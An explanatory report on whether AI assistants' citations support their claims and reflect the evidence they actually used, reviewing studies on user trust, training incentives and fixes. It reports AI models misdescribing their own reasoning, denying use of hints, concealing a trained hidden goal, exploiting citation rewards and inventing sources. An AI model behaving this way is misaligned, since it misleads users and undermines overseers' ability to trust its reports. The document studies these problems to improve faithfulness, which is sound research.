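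Their other main argument is weaker. When they sampled 16 responses to each question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model, but stayed below 50% for the other two. They see this as a sign of incompleteness. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its responses would also reach nearly 90% in 16 attempts, and a user normally sees one response. For hints in the question's metadata or formatting, sampling more responses made little difference.

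If an assistant uses four sources and cites three, the omission could be excused as incompleteness. That excuse doesn't cover a citation that contradicts the claim, because the problem is a source the assistant included. Such a citation is more like an explanation that describes a process the model didn't use.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of such a gap. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced its internal activity. One path estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the full paper.

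Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. Something similar could happen with citations. A model is trained on many texts in which a claim about Uganda comes with a source about Uganda, so it could learn which sources usually accompany which claims without learning to report what it used to produce its answer. This would fit the evidence that one small model's citations depend on matching names. But no experiment has shown that models learn to cite this way, and the tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation.

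### People make up explanations too

Psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives a false explanation of their own behaviour. In a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by thinking of plausible causes rather than by observing the actual ones.

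In a 2005 experiment on what they called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then secretly swapped the photographs and asked the participants to explain their choice. Participants missed most of the swaps and defended a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the other face had.

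These experiments show that an explanation can be false without any intent to mislead. They also cast some doubt on the 54% figure from Teplitskiy and colleagues, which depends on researchers knowing what influenced them.

The comparison with citations has limits. The psychologists and the researchers who planted hints knew the real cause because they had arranged it themselves. When an assistant cites a page that contradicts its answer, nobody knows what caused the answer, and it may have been the page itself if the model misread it. The shoppers were also explaining why they had chosen something, whereas a model that adds "[3]" because its instructions require a citation may not be explaining why it gave its answer.

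Readers can check a citation against a public source, so anyone who opens the page can see that it gives 1934. They can't check a shopper's reasons or Claude's account of carrying the 1 this way. Both explanations sound right, and it took experiments to show that they were wrong.

### When would a mismatch be deception?

A contradicting citation gives readers a false impression of what the page contains, but so does an honest mistake. Deception normally also requires that the speaker believes the statement is false and makes it in order to mislead. Showing that a model was deceptive would therefore require evidence that it had detected the conflict when it wrote the citation, and that misleading the reader served some goal or earned some reward.

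Written reasoning could provide the first kind of evidence. If an assistant writes in its reasoning that the page gives 1934, but then cites the page for 1932 in its answer without comment, a misreading could not explain the mismatch. Models sometimes mention things in their reasoning that they leave out of their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes a keyword analysis in which 87.5% of reasoning texts acknowledged a hint but only 28.6% of answers did. Such an omission can be innocent, because answers are shorter than the reasoning behind them.

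Qwen2.5-14B's warnings about altered sources show that it could detect conflicts between a passage and its memory, but not whether it detected the conflict when it answered from memory and cited the passages anyway.

Evidence that a model cites contradicting pages on purpose is harder to find. One test would be whether it cites them more often when told that nobody will check. The model would also have to be free to leave the citation out, unlike the one in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment. The training of the search agents they tested ignored the choice of passage, which is enough to explain the agents' errors. There would be more reason to suspect a purpose if training rewarded a model for citations that look convincing to a lenient judge.

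Some cases fall between error and deception. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of. They compared this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, or making statements without caring whether they are true. If a model cites a page because it mentions the right name, whatever else the page says, that would also be closer to bullshitting than to lying.

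Other experiments come closer to showing deception. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes models that denied seeing any hints in a question while demonstrably using them. Anthropic also studied a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. It was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found signs of it in the model's internal activity. Evidence that a model's internal states conflict with what it tells the user would justify calling a false citation deceptive, but the planting and editing experiments didn't test for this.

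People can also deceive users with citations that a model produced without deception. For example, a company deceives its users if it knows that its system adds links after writing the answer but tells them that the answer is based on those pages.

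## Do readers notice when citations fail?

Readers rarely notice when a citation fails, mainly because they rarely open the links. In experiments, people trust an answer slightly more when it has citations, and replacing a good link with a broken or irrelevant one has little effect on their trust. But citations help people catch wrong answers when they have a reason to check and can easily reach the evidence.

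### How often do people open the links?

Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in about 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) bases this figure on the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different searches, 12,593 produced a summary.

Pew's method could have missed some clicks, because the researchers reran the searches in April to see what the summaries contained and recorded at most three of the links in each. But it would have to have missed nine in ten clicks for the true rate to be 10%. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean readers are careless, since many searches are about things that nobody would bother to check.

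Hover and click rates are higher when people have to judge an answer's accuracy, but still low. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%, though 12 students are too few to rank the assistants. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for assistants with poor references.

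*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US users of AI, and most said they verify answers at least some of the time. People may say this and still check rarely. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) recorded what people did, and found that 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one, but they did so for only 9.8% of the answers.

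Experts aren't much more diligent. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they don't thoroughly check references, which helps explain how invented ones got past the reviewers at NeurIPS. Some people also check in ways unlikely to reveal a mistake. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who highly trusted a chatbot tended to ask it to confirm its own answer instead of consulting outside sources.

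### Do failed citations still earn trust?

Ding and colleagues had 303 people type ten questions of their choice into a website that used ChatGPT to answer them. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The website found the citations by searching Google for the text of the answer, and nobody made sure that they supported it. The website showed 87 participants random citations taken from other people's questions.

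Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that making them random lowered it by 0.27. Trust would therefore still be 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but they don't report a test of that 0.13-point difference.

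These estimates are also less certain than they look. The analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave ten and some people are more trusting than others. Random and relevant citations also looked the same unless participants hovered over a citation's number to see its web address. They did this for only about one answer in ten, so hovering would have to lower trust by almost three points each time to explain a gap of 0.27 points on its own. Yet answers whose random citations people had checked still averaged 7.55. Part of the gap may therefore be a chance difference between the groups.

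Participants gave lower ratings to answers they had checked. This doesn't show that checking reduces trust, because people chose when to check and may have done so when they already had doubts. Hovering over a random citation didn't lower their trust in later answers.

A larger experiment found that people trusted answers with a bad link about as much as answers with only good ones. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral had 4,927 US adults rate Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The 785 people who saw references trusted the answers 0.091 points more on a seven-point scale than people who saw the same text without them. The effect of showing references was tiny but unlikely to be due to chance, since a difference this large came up only about 3% of the time when the researchers repeatedly shuffled people between the groups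 at random.

For seven of the questions, Li and Aral also made a version with one bad link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. The bad link lowered trust by 0.021 points (95% confidence interval roughly −0.05 to 0.01), so any overall effect was very small. The result for irrelevant pages alone is much less certain (−0.14 to 0.12), and its interval includes drops larger than the whole benefit of having references.

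Neither experiment deliberately tested a cited page that contradicts the answer, but Li and Aral found one by accident. Google's answer recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, while the cited article recommended it for a much wider age range. Li and Aral left the tetanus question out of the comparison because they had no version with valid references.

Any trust that citations add may not last once people learn whether the answer was right, though outside an experiment they usually aren't told. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various signs of confidence or sourcing. These signs had a small effect on people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared when people found out whether the answer was correct.

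### Do users prefer answers with more citations?

Users tend to prefer answers with more citations, and citations to irrelevant pages seem to increase this preference almost as much as citations to supporting ones. The evidence comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous AI models with search and vote for the better answer. The site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025.

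To find out what voters favoured, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses. They added differences between the two answers, such as the number of citations:

log(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = *s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ + β*d*

Here *s* is each model's strength, *d* is the difference between the answers on a standardised scale, and β is how strongly that difference is associated with winning. If the models are equally strong and answer A is one unit ahead on citations, a β of 0.209 means A has a 55% chance of winning.

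For about 780 of the conversations, the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash label whether each cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim it was cited for.

| What answer A has more of | β | A's chance of winning when one unit ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of any kind | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Contradicting citations | Not statistically significant | No clear effect |

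Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones. That is plausible, since people rarely open links, but the votes don't prove it. Answers with more citations may be longer or cover more of the question, and voters preferred longer answers (β = 0.334). LLM judges also make mistakes, so some pages labeled irrelevant may have supported the claim, which would make the two kinds of citation look more alike. The lack of a clear effect for contradicting citations is even weaker evidence, because contradictions are usually rare and a sample of this size could easily miss a penalty for them.

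Voters clearly care about more than citations. Models that reason before answering generally did better in the arena, even though they cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning.

### Could these preferences teach models to cite badly?

Developers often train an assistant on human preferences. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. If those people reward citations without opening them, this training can teach the assistant to add sources that don't support its claims.

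How much it gains depends on how often raters check. Suppose a rater opens a share *q* of the links. A link that the rater doesn't open earns the answer *g* points, and one that the rater opens and finds unsupportive costs it *L* points. The average gain from adding a bad link is then:

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qL*

Adding a bad link increases the expected reward whenever *L*, the penalty if a rater opens it, is less than *g*(1 − *q*)/*q*, where *g* is the reward for an unopened link and *q* is the share of links that raters open. If raters open 10% of links, the penalty must be more than nine times the reward to discourage adding a bad one. If they open 1%, it must be more than 99 times the reward. A supporting link would still earn more reward on average, so training still somewhat favors using one when the model can find it. But when the model has no supporting page and the penalty is below the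 threshold, adding a bad link earns more reward on average than leaving the claim uncited.

This effect on training is still an inference. Neither Search Arena, which measured preferences, nor the trust experiments trained a model on their results. Search Arena's voters were also members of the public, whereas a developer could pay raters to open every link. The closest evidence is Gao and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, in which picking the answers whose citations an automatic checker scored highest raised those scores almost twice as much as it raised human ratings. This shows how selecting answers with a flawed judge can reward bad citations, but the judge was a program and the experiment didn't involve training.

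Opening a few links may not remove the incentive, because good and bad citations often appear together. In Jeong's audit of biomedical answers, 73% of the otherwise well-grounded answers that cited a wrong paper also had a citation that supported a claim. A rater who opened only that one would see nothing wrong. Jeong detected no link between citing a wrong paper and failing the benchmark's test of whether the whole answer was grounded in evidence, so a reward based on that test would do little to discourage wrong citations.

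### When do citations help readers?

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that citations can make people better at judging answers. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it gave clickable sources. With sources, people were more likely to accept Theta's correct answers and less likely to accept its wrong ones. Explanations made them more likely to accept both.

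This seems to conflict with Li and Aral's result, perhaps because the tasks were different. Kim and colleagues' participants had to work out the right answer, so they had a reason to open the sources, and a good source could show them that Theta was wrong. Li and Aral's participants only had to say how much they trusted a text, which could be true even if a link in it was broken.

Showing the relevant passages can save time without making people much worse at spotting errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, including one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta. Participants received the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, or an AI-written explanation of why the answer was right.

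People given the three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those given the full article, and faster. This is encouraging because the program chose paragraphs that resembled the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. The full article may still be better for complicated answers. The model's explanations also saved time, but people who read them missed more errors. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm.

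A citation can also show how the system arrived at a claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that analyses website visits and lets users hover over a number to see the calculation behind it. In one example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandon their shopping carts. Hovering over the figure shows that 67.3% of South African mobile visitors put something in a cart and 36% reached the checkout. The 31.3% is the difference between these two figures, so it is a share of all South African mobile visitors, while nearly half of those who put something in a cart abandoned it.

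Law and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 90 people each. In the first, where every claim was correct, people rated claims with these citations as more accurate than claims with no explanation. In the second, which included errors, people rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with computer code or no explanation. The results may not apply to web search, where a linked page can be long and doesn't show how the assistant used it.

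## What makes citations match the answer and the evidence used?

A developer who wants better citations has to decide which problem to fix. The cited source may not support the claim, the supporting words may be hard to find, or the model may not have used the source to produce its answer. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved, and researchers have tested most remedies only on whether the cited source supports the claim.

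### Checking and revising after writing

An early remedy was to correct the model's answer after it was written. RARR, which Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, works on the output of any text-generating model. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023), it finds sources for a draft and edits unsupported content while keeping as much of the original text as it can. Researchers call this preservation, which Schreieder and colleagues define as how much of the original text survives the revision. Preservation matters because a system could achieve perfect support by deleting every claim that is hard to source.

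Suppose a draft dates the Tarnwick footbridge to May 1932 and the search finds a page that gives May 1934. If the editor changes the date to match, the page both supports the new claim and helped cause it. But if the page also gives May 1932, the draft stays the same and the page has had no influence on it.

Saxena and colleagues compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards, using Llama-3.1-8B for all but one of their eight methods. The fairest comparison is between the two versions that use ordinary retrieval:

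| Dataset | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterwards | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Here, "correctness" is an F1 score against a list of known correct citations, and "coverage" is the share of that list that the answer includes. Adding citations after writing the answer gave better coverage on all four datasets, but correctness was worse on three and it took longer on three. Saxena and colleagues still recommend it for high-stakes uses, partly because human reviewers found every claim properly supported in 78% of its answers, compared with 69% for citing while writing. However, those percentages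 average over different mixes of methods.

The paper defines coverage and citation recall in almost the same words, yet one method scored 62.0% on the first and 27.7% on the second. On ALCE, adding citations afterwards without retrieval scored 88.1% for correctness, compared with 34.0% with retrieval, yet the researchers conclude that retrieval helps on every dataset. These inconsistencies make the comparison weak evidence for either approach. It also didn't test contradictions or whether the sources influenced the answers.

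### How can a better citation be less faithful?

When a checker replaces a bad source with a good one, the citation becomes correct, but the model had already written the claim without using the new source. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 cited claims, 882 citations were faithful, 80 were correct but unfaithful, and 38 led to pages that contradicted the claim.

Suppose a checker replaces all 38 contradicting pages with pages that agree with the answer. Correctness rises from 96.2% to 100%, but the number of faithful citations stays at 882. If the checker also wrongly rejects 5% of the good citations and replaces them with other supporting pages, correctness is still 100%, but the number of faithful citations falls by about 44, to 838.

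The swap can also hide a mistake. In 18 of the 38 cases, the model had misread the page it cited, and a reader who followed the original link would have seen the conflict. After the swap, the reader sees a page that agrees with the claim, though that page may itself be wrong. A checker should consider changing the claim before it looks for a new source, and search for evidence both for and against the claim.

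### Quoting the exact words

A quote lets readers check a claim without searching through a long page. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Another model wrote the questions from the guidelines, and all 14 received the same retrieved sections for each question. The prompt asked for two or three sentences, with a short exact quote for each claim. A program checked that each quote appeared in the cited section, and an LLM judge decided whether the quotes supported the whole claim.

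| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | Same, after adding evidence from the sections the model read | Fully supported with a stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
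| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% | 8.3% |

Most models could copy quotes accurately but often quoted too little. Claude Opus 5, for example, advised a patient to take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quote included the aspirin recommendation but not the timing. When the judge searched the sections the models had read, it usually found the missing detail.

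The original prompt asked for a short passage, while the stricter one asked for a passage that supports every point in the claim. The stricter prompt made quotes about 27% longer on average and, for 13 of the 14 models, raised the share of all claims that were fully supported. GPT-4.1 mini did worse because it attached exact quotes to fewer claims. The gain for Claude Opus 5 is probably smaller than the table shows, since the model scored about 43% in two other runs with the original prompt.

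The judge found contradictions in only 2 of the 7,049 claims with an exact quote, or 0.03%. Two other judges found 6 and 11. These rates are far below the 4.1% that Xu and colleagues found in AI Overviews, but they don't show that the answers rarely contradicted the guidelines. The judges saw only the words the model quoted, and a model is unlikely to quote words that contradict its claim. For example, a model could quote the headline about May 1932 from the invented history of Tarnwick and leave out the paragraph about the delay.

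The judge's verdicts on support are fairly reliable, since two people agreed with it on 91% and 89% of 70 cases. But the judge had found no support or a contradiction in only ten of those cases, so they provide little evidence of how well it detects contradictions. The test also didn't examine whether the model used the cited evidence to produce its answer. A model could answer from memory and then find a suitable quote.

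In January 2025, Anthropic launched Citations, a feature that returns citations with Claude's answers. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on LongBench-Cite, with GPT-4o judging whether the cited sentences supported each statement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with this feature had an F1 score of 81.3, compared with 67.2 for the older Claude 3 Sonnet when prompted to cite. The newer model may explain much of the difference.

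The feature had trouble dividing Chinese documents into sentences, and it cited passages of about 800 tokens. Chuang and colleagues therefore divided the text themselves before the main test, in which citations averaged 89 tokens. A citation to the right passage isn't much help if the reader has to search through hundreds of words.

Building an answer from quotes can make it less useful. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had people evaluate answers ranging from lists of source snippets to free rewriting. As the answers became freer, their perceived usefulness rose by up to 200%, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50%, and people took up to three times as long to check the citations. Some of the decline in citations was inevitable because the researchers had told GPT-4 to add information to the freest version. The clinical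 system avoids part of this trade-off by writing ordinary prose and attaching the quotes as notes.

### Choosing the evidence first

In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), Slobodkin and colleagues have the model select short pieces of the source documents before it writes. The model then writes from those pieces, which can also serve as citations. This makes the sources more likely to shape the answer than if the model looked for them after finishing a draft.

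Choosing evidence first doesn't guarantee that the source will shape the answer. A model could select a passage that dates a footbridge to May 1934 and still write 1932, the year it remembers. An editing test like the one by Abbas and colleagues would detect this. Choosing evidence first can also reduce coverage, because the model may leave out something important and have no evidence for it when it writes.

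Staying close to the evidence also matters after the model has chosen it. In Worledge and colleagues' test, GPT-4 rewrote an answer made of selected quotes, and citations got worse as the rewriting became freer. In Hirsch and colleagues' experiment with AI-Q, giving the final model original snippets instead of notes improved citation precision.

### Rewarding citations that the answer depends on

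Strengthening the internal components that control citing makes a model cite more often, but it doesn't teach the model which sources to choose. SelfCite addresses that choice by rewarding citations that the answer depends on. For each statement, the model calculates how likely it would be to write the same words with only the cited text, and how likely with everything except the cited text:

reward = log P(statement | only the cited text) − log P(statement | everything except the cited text)

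The reward is high when the cited text is enough to produce the statement and the remaining text isn't. In the ContextCite example about Tarnwick, the model writes "May 1932" after reading a town history (A), a newspaper report (B) and a page about paint (C). The paint page doesn't affect the date, so the probability of "May 1932" is the same with the history alone as with the history and the paint page together.

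| Pages cited | Probability with only these pages | Probability with only the other pages | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 98.8% | 10.0% | 2.29 |
| A | 90.0% | 50.0% | 0.59 |
| B | 50.0% | 90.0% | −0.59 |
| C | 10.0% | 98.8% | −2.29 |
| A, B and C | 98.8% | 10.0% | 2.29 |

Citing both the history and the newspaper gets a much higher reward than citing either alone. But adding the paint page doesn't lower the reward, so the model has no incentive to leave out irrelevant sources. Chuang and colleagues found a similar problem in training. The citations with the highest rewards tended to be longer, and when a model was trained to prefer them, its average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens and its precision on one dataset fell from 77.9 to 62.9. They fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter, rejected citations, so that length no longer distinguished preferred citations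 from rejected ones. Precision then rose to 82.3.

Developers can use the reward in two ways. They can have the system generate ten possible citations for each statement and keep the best, or they can train the model to prefer the highest-scoring citations. On LongBench-Cite, the first approach raised a model's F1 score from 73.8 to 77.5, the second raised it to 77.9, and both together raised it to 79.1. Picking the best of ten requires extra computing for every answer, which training avoids. Training also left the accuracy of the answers almost unchanged.

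The reward measures how much a source contributes to the answer, but the benchmark measures whether the source supports the statement. The results therefore show that this reward can improve support, but not that it makes citations more faithful. Like ContextCite's scores, the reward can be high for a page the model misread, and it is close to zero for every page if the model already knows the answer.

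Zhou and colleagues trained models to report what information they used, then tested whether the reports were accurate. Their method, CREDIT, starts with the same removal test they used on the frontier models. It then rewrites the final line of the model's original response to name the information if the answer depended on it, or to say "none" if it didn't. The researchers then train the model on these corrected responses.

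Training raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B's reports on users' suggestions from 0.49, about the same as guessing, to 0.86. Explaining the rule in the prompt raised it only to 0.51. With passages that argued for a wrong answer, training raised accuracy from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. When two pieces of information supported different answers, three models improved from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79. Answers didn't become clearly less accurate. However, making the training data requires several extra responses per example, and the tests used questions with short answers.

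This is the best evidence so far that training can improve reports of causal use, but it doesn't address whether the cited sources support the answer. CREDIT also gives readers little to check when the model can answer without sources. If Qwen would have written "May 1932" anyway, it should report "none", even if it was given a page that confirms the date. An assistant could use separate labels for sources that changed its answer and sources that confirm it.

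### Citation rewards for search agents

Training search agents only on correct answers did little for faithful citation in Khan and Bhuyan's planting test, and it can also reduce support. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained agents on questions that require several linked facts. One version earned a reward only for a correct final answer. Another also earned a reward for its citations:

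reward = 0.7 × *C* + 0.3 × *C* × *F*

*C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *F* is the share of facts that are both supported by the cited pages and connected to the answer, divided by the highest such share among the agent's attempts at that question. A correct answer with no supported facts scores 0.7, and a wrong answer scores 0 regardless of its citations.

| Result for the 30-billion-parameter agent | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for answers only | Rewarded for answers and citations |
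|---|---|---|---|
| Supported facts per question, out of 10.1 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Pages cited per question | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Correct answers on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions | 20.5% | 18.9% | 24.8% |

The citation reward prevented the loss of support and also improved accuracy when the agents had room for long searches. The figures for supported facts are less independent than those for accuracy, because the agents were trained on the same kind of score. An advantage of that score over many citation checks is that an LLM judge compares each fact with the text the agent received, rather than with a page that may have changed since.

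When the researchers stopped requiring facts to connect to the answer, agents exploited the reward by finding people or things that fitted individual facts but were unrelated to the answer. The method also needs a judge for every attempt and questions whose facts are known in advance, so it may not work as well for open-ended research. Raising the weight on citations from 0.3 to 0.5 made a smaller agent less accurate on all four benchmarks.

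The reward treats a contradicted fact the same as one that the page doesn't mention. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains deep research agents, has a similar weakness. Its judge labels a statement "partially supported" whether a small part of the statement is missing from the source or contradicts the source. An agent therefore has no extra incentive to avoid contradicting its source on a detail such as a date or a dose.

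*ATTRICITE* (2026) instead rewards a small search agent for finding the paper that a human author cited for a given passage. This could teach the agent to find plausible sources, but human authors are an imperfect model for faithful citation. The survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues found that researchers often cite works that they say had little influence on them.

A reward that counts citations without checking them could lead models to invent sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) built a scorer that considered only surface features of citations. Answers from models with post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, scored higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. But post-training had also raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi says this doesn't prove that rewards cause models to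 invent sources, because the experiments didn't vary the reward during training.

### When should an assistant report a conflict or abstain?

As the examples from Cattan and colleagues showed, an assistant can usually ignore an outdated page but should report a genuine dispute. If no page addresses the question, the assistant can decline to answer, or answer from memory without a citation and say that it is doing so.

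A reasonable rule is to report a conflict between sources if it could change what the reader does or believes about the question, since mentioning every disagreement would fill answers with old figures and typos. A disagreement over a drug dose clearly qualifies, while one over when a bridge opened may matter only to someone who asked for the date.

A simple calculation shows when an assistant should abstain. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points, and declining to answer is worth 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering is better when:

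*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

An assistant should be more than 50% sure before answering if the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct answer, and more than 90% sure if the penalty is nine times the reward. If there is no penalty, guessing is always at least as good as declining. Naboulsi describes a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that standard training and evaluation encourage confident guessing in this way. The reward that Zhang, Lv and colleagues used has the same problem, because an agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or answers wrongly.

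Allowing a model to abstain may not be enough to make it do so. Naboulsi found that open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters almost never abstained, even when the prompt allowed it. Stronger models may respond better. In a 2026 experiment by Ren and colleagues on shortcuts in science problems, which Naboulsi discusses, frontier models' abstention rate rose from 0% to 27.3% when prompts permitted abstention.

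An assistant also has to find a conflict before it can report one. In the TREC task, most of the abstracts that systems offered as contradictions didn't contradict the claim. Readers who see many false warnings will probably learn to ignore the real ones.
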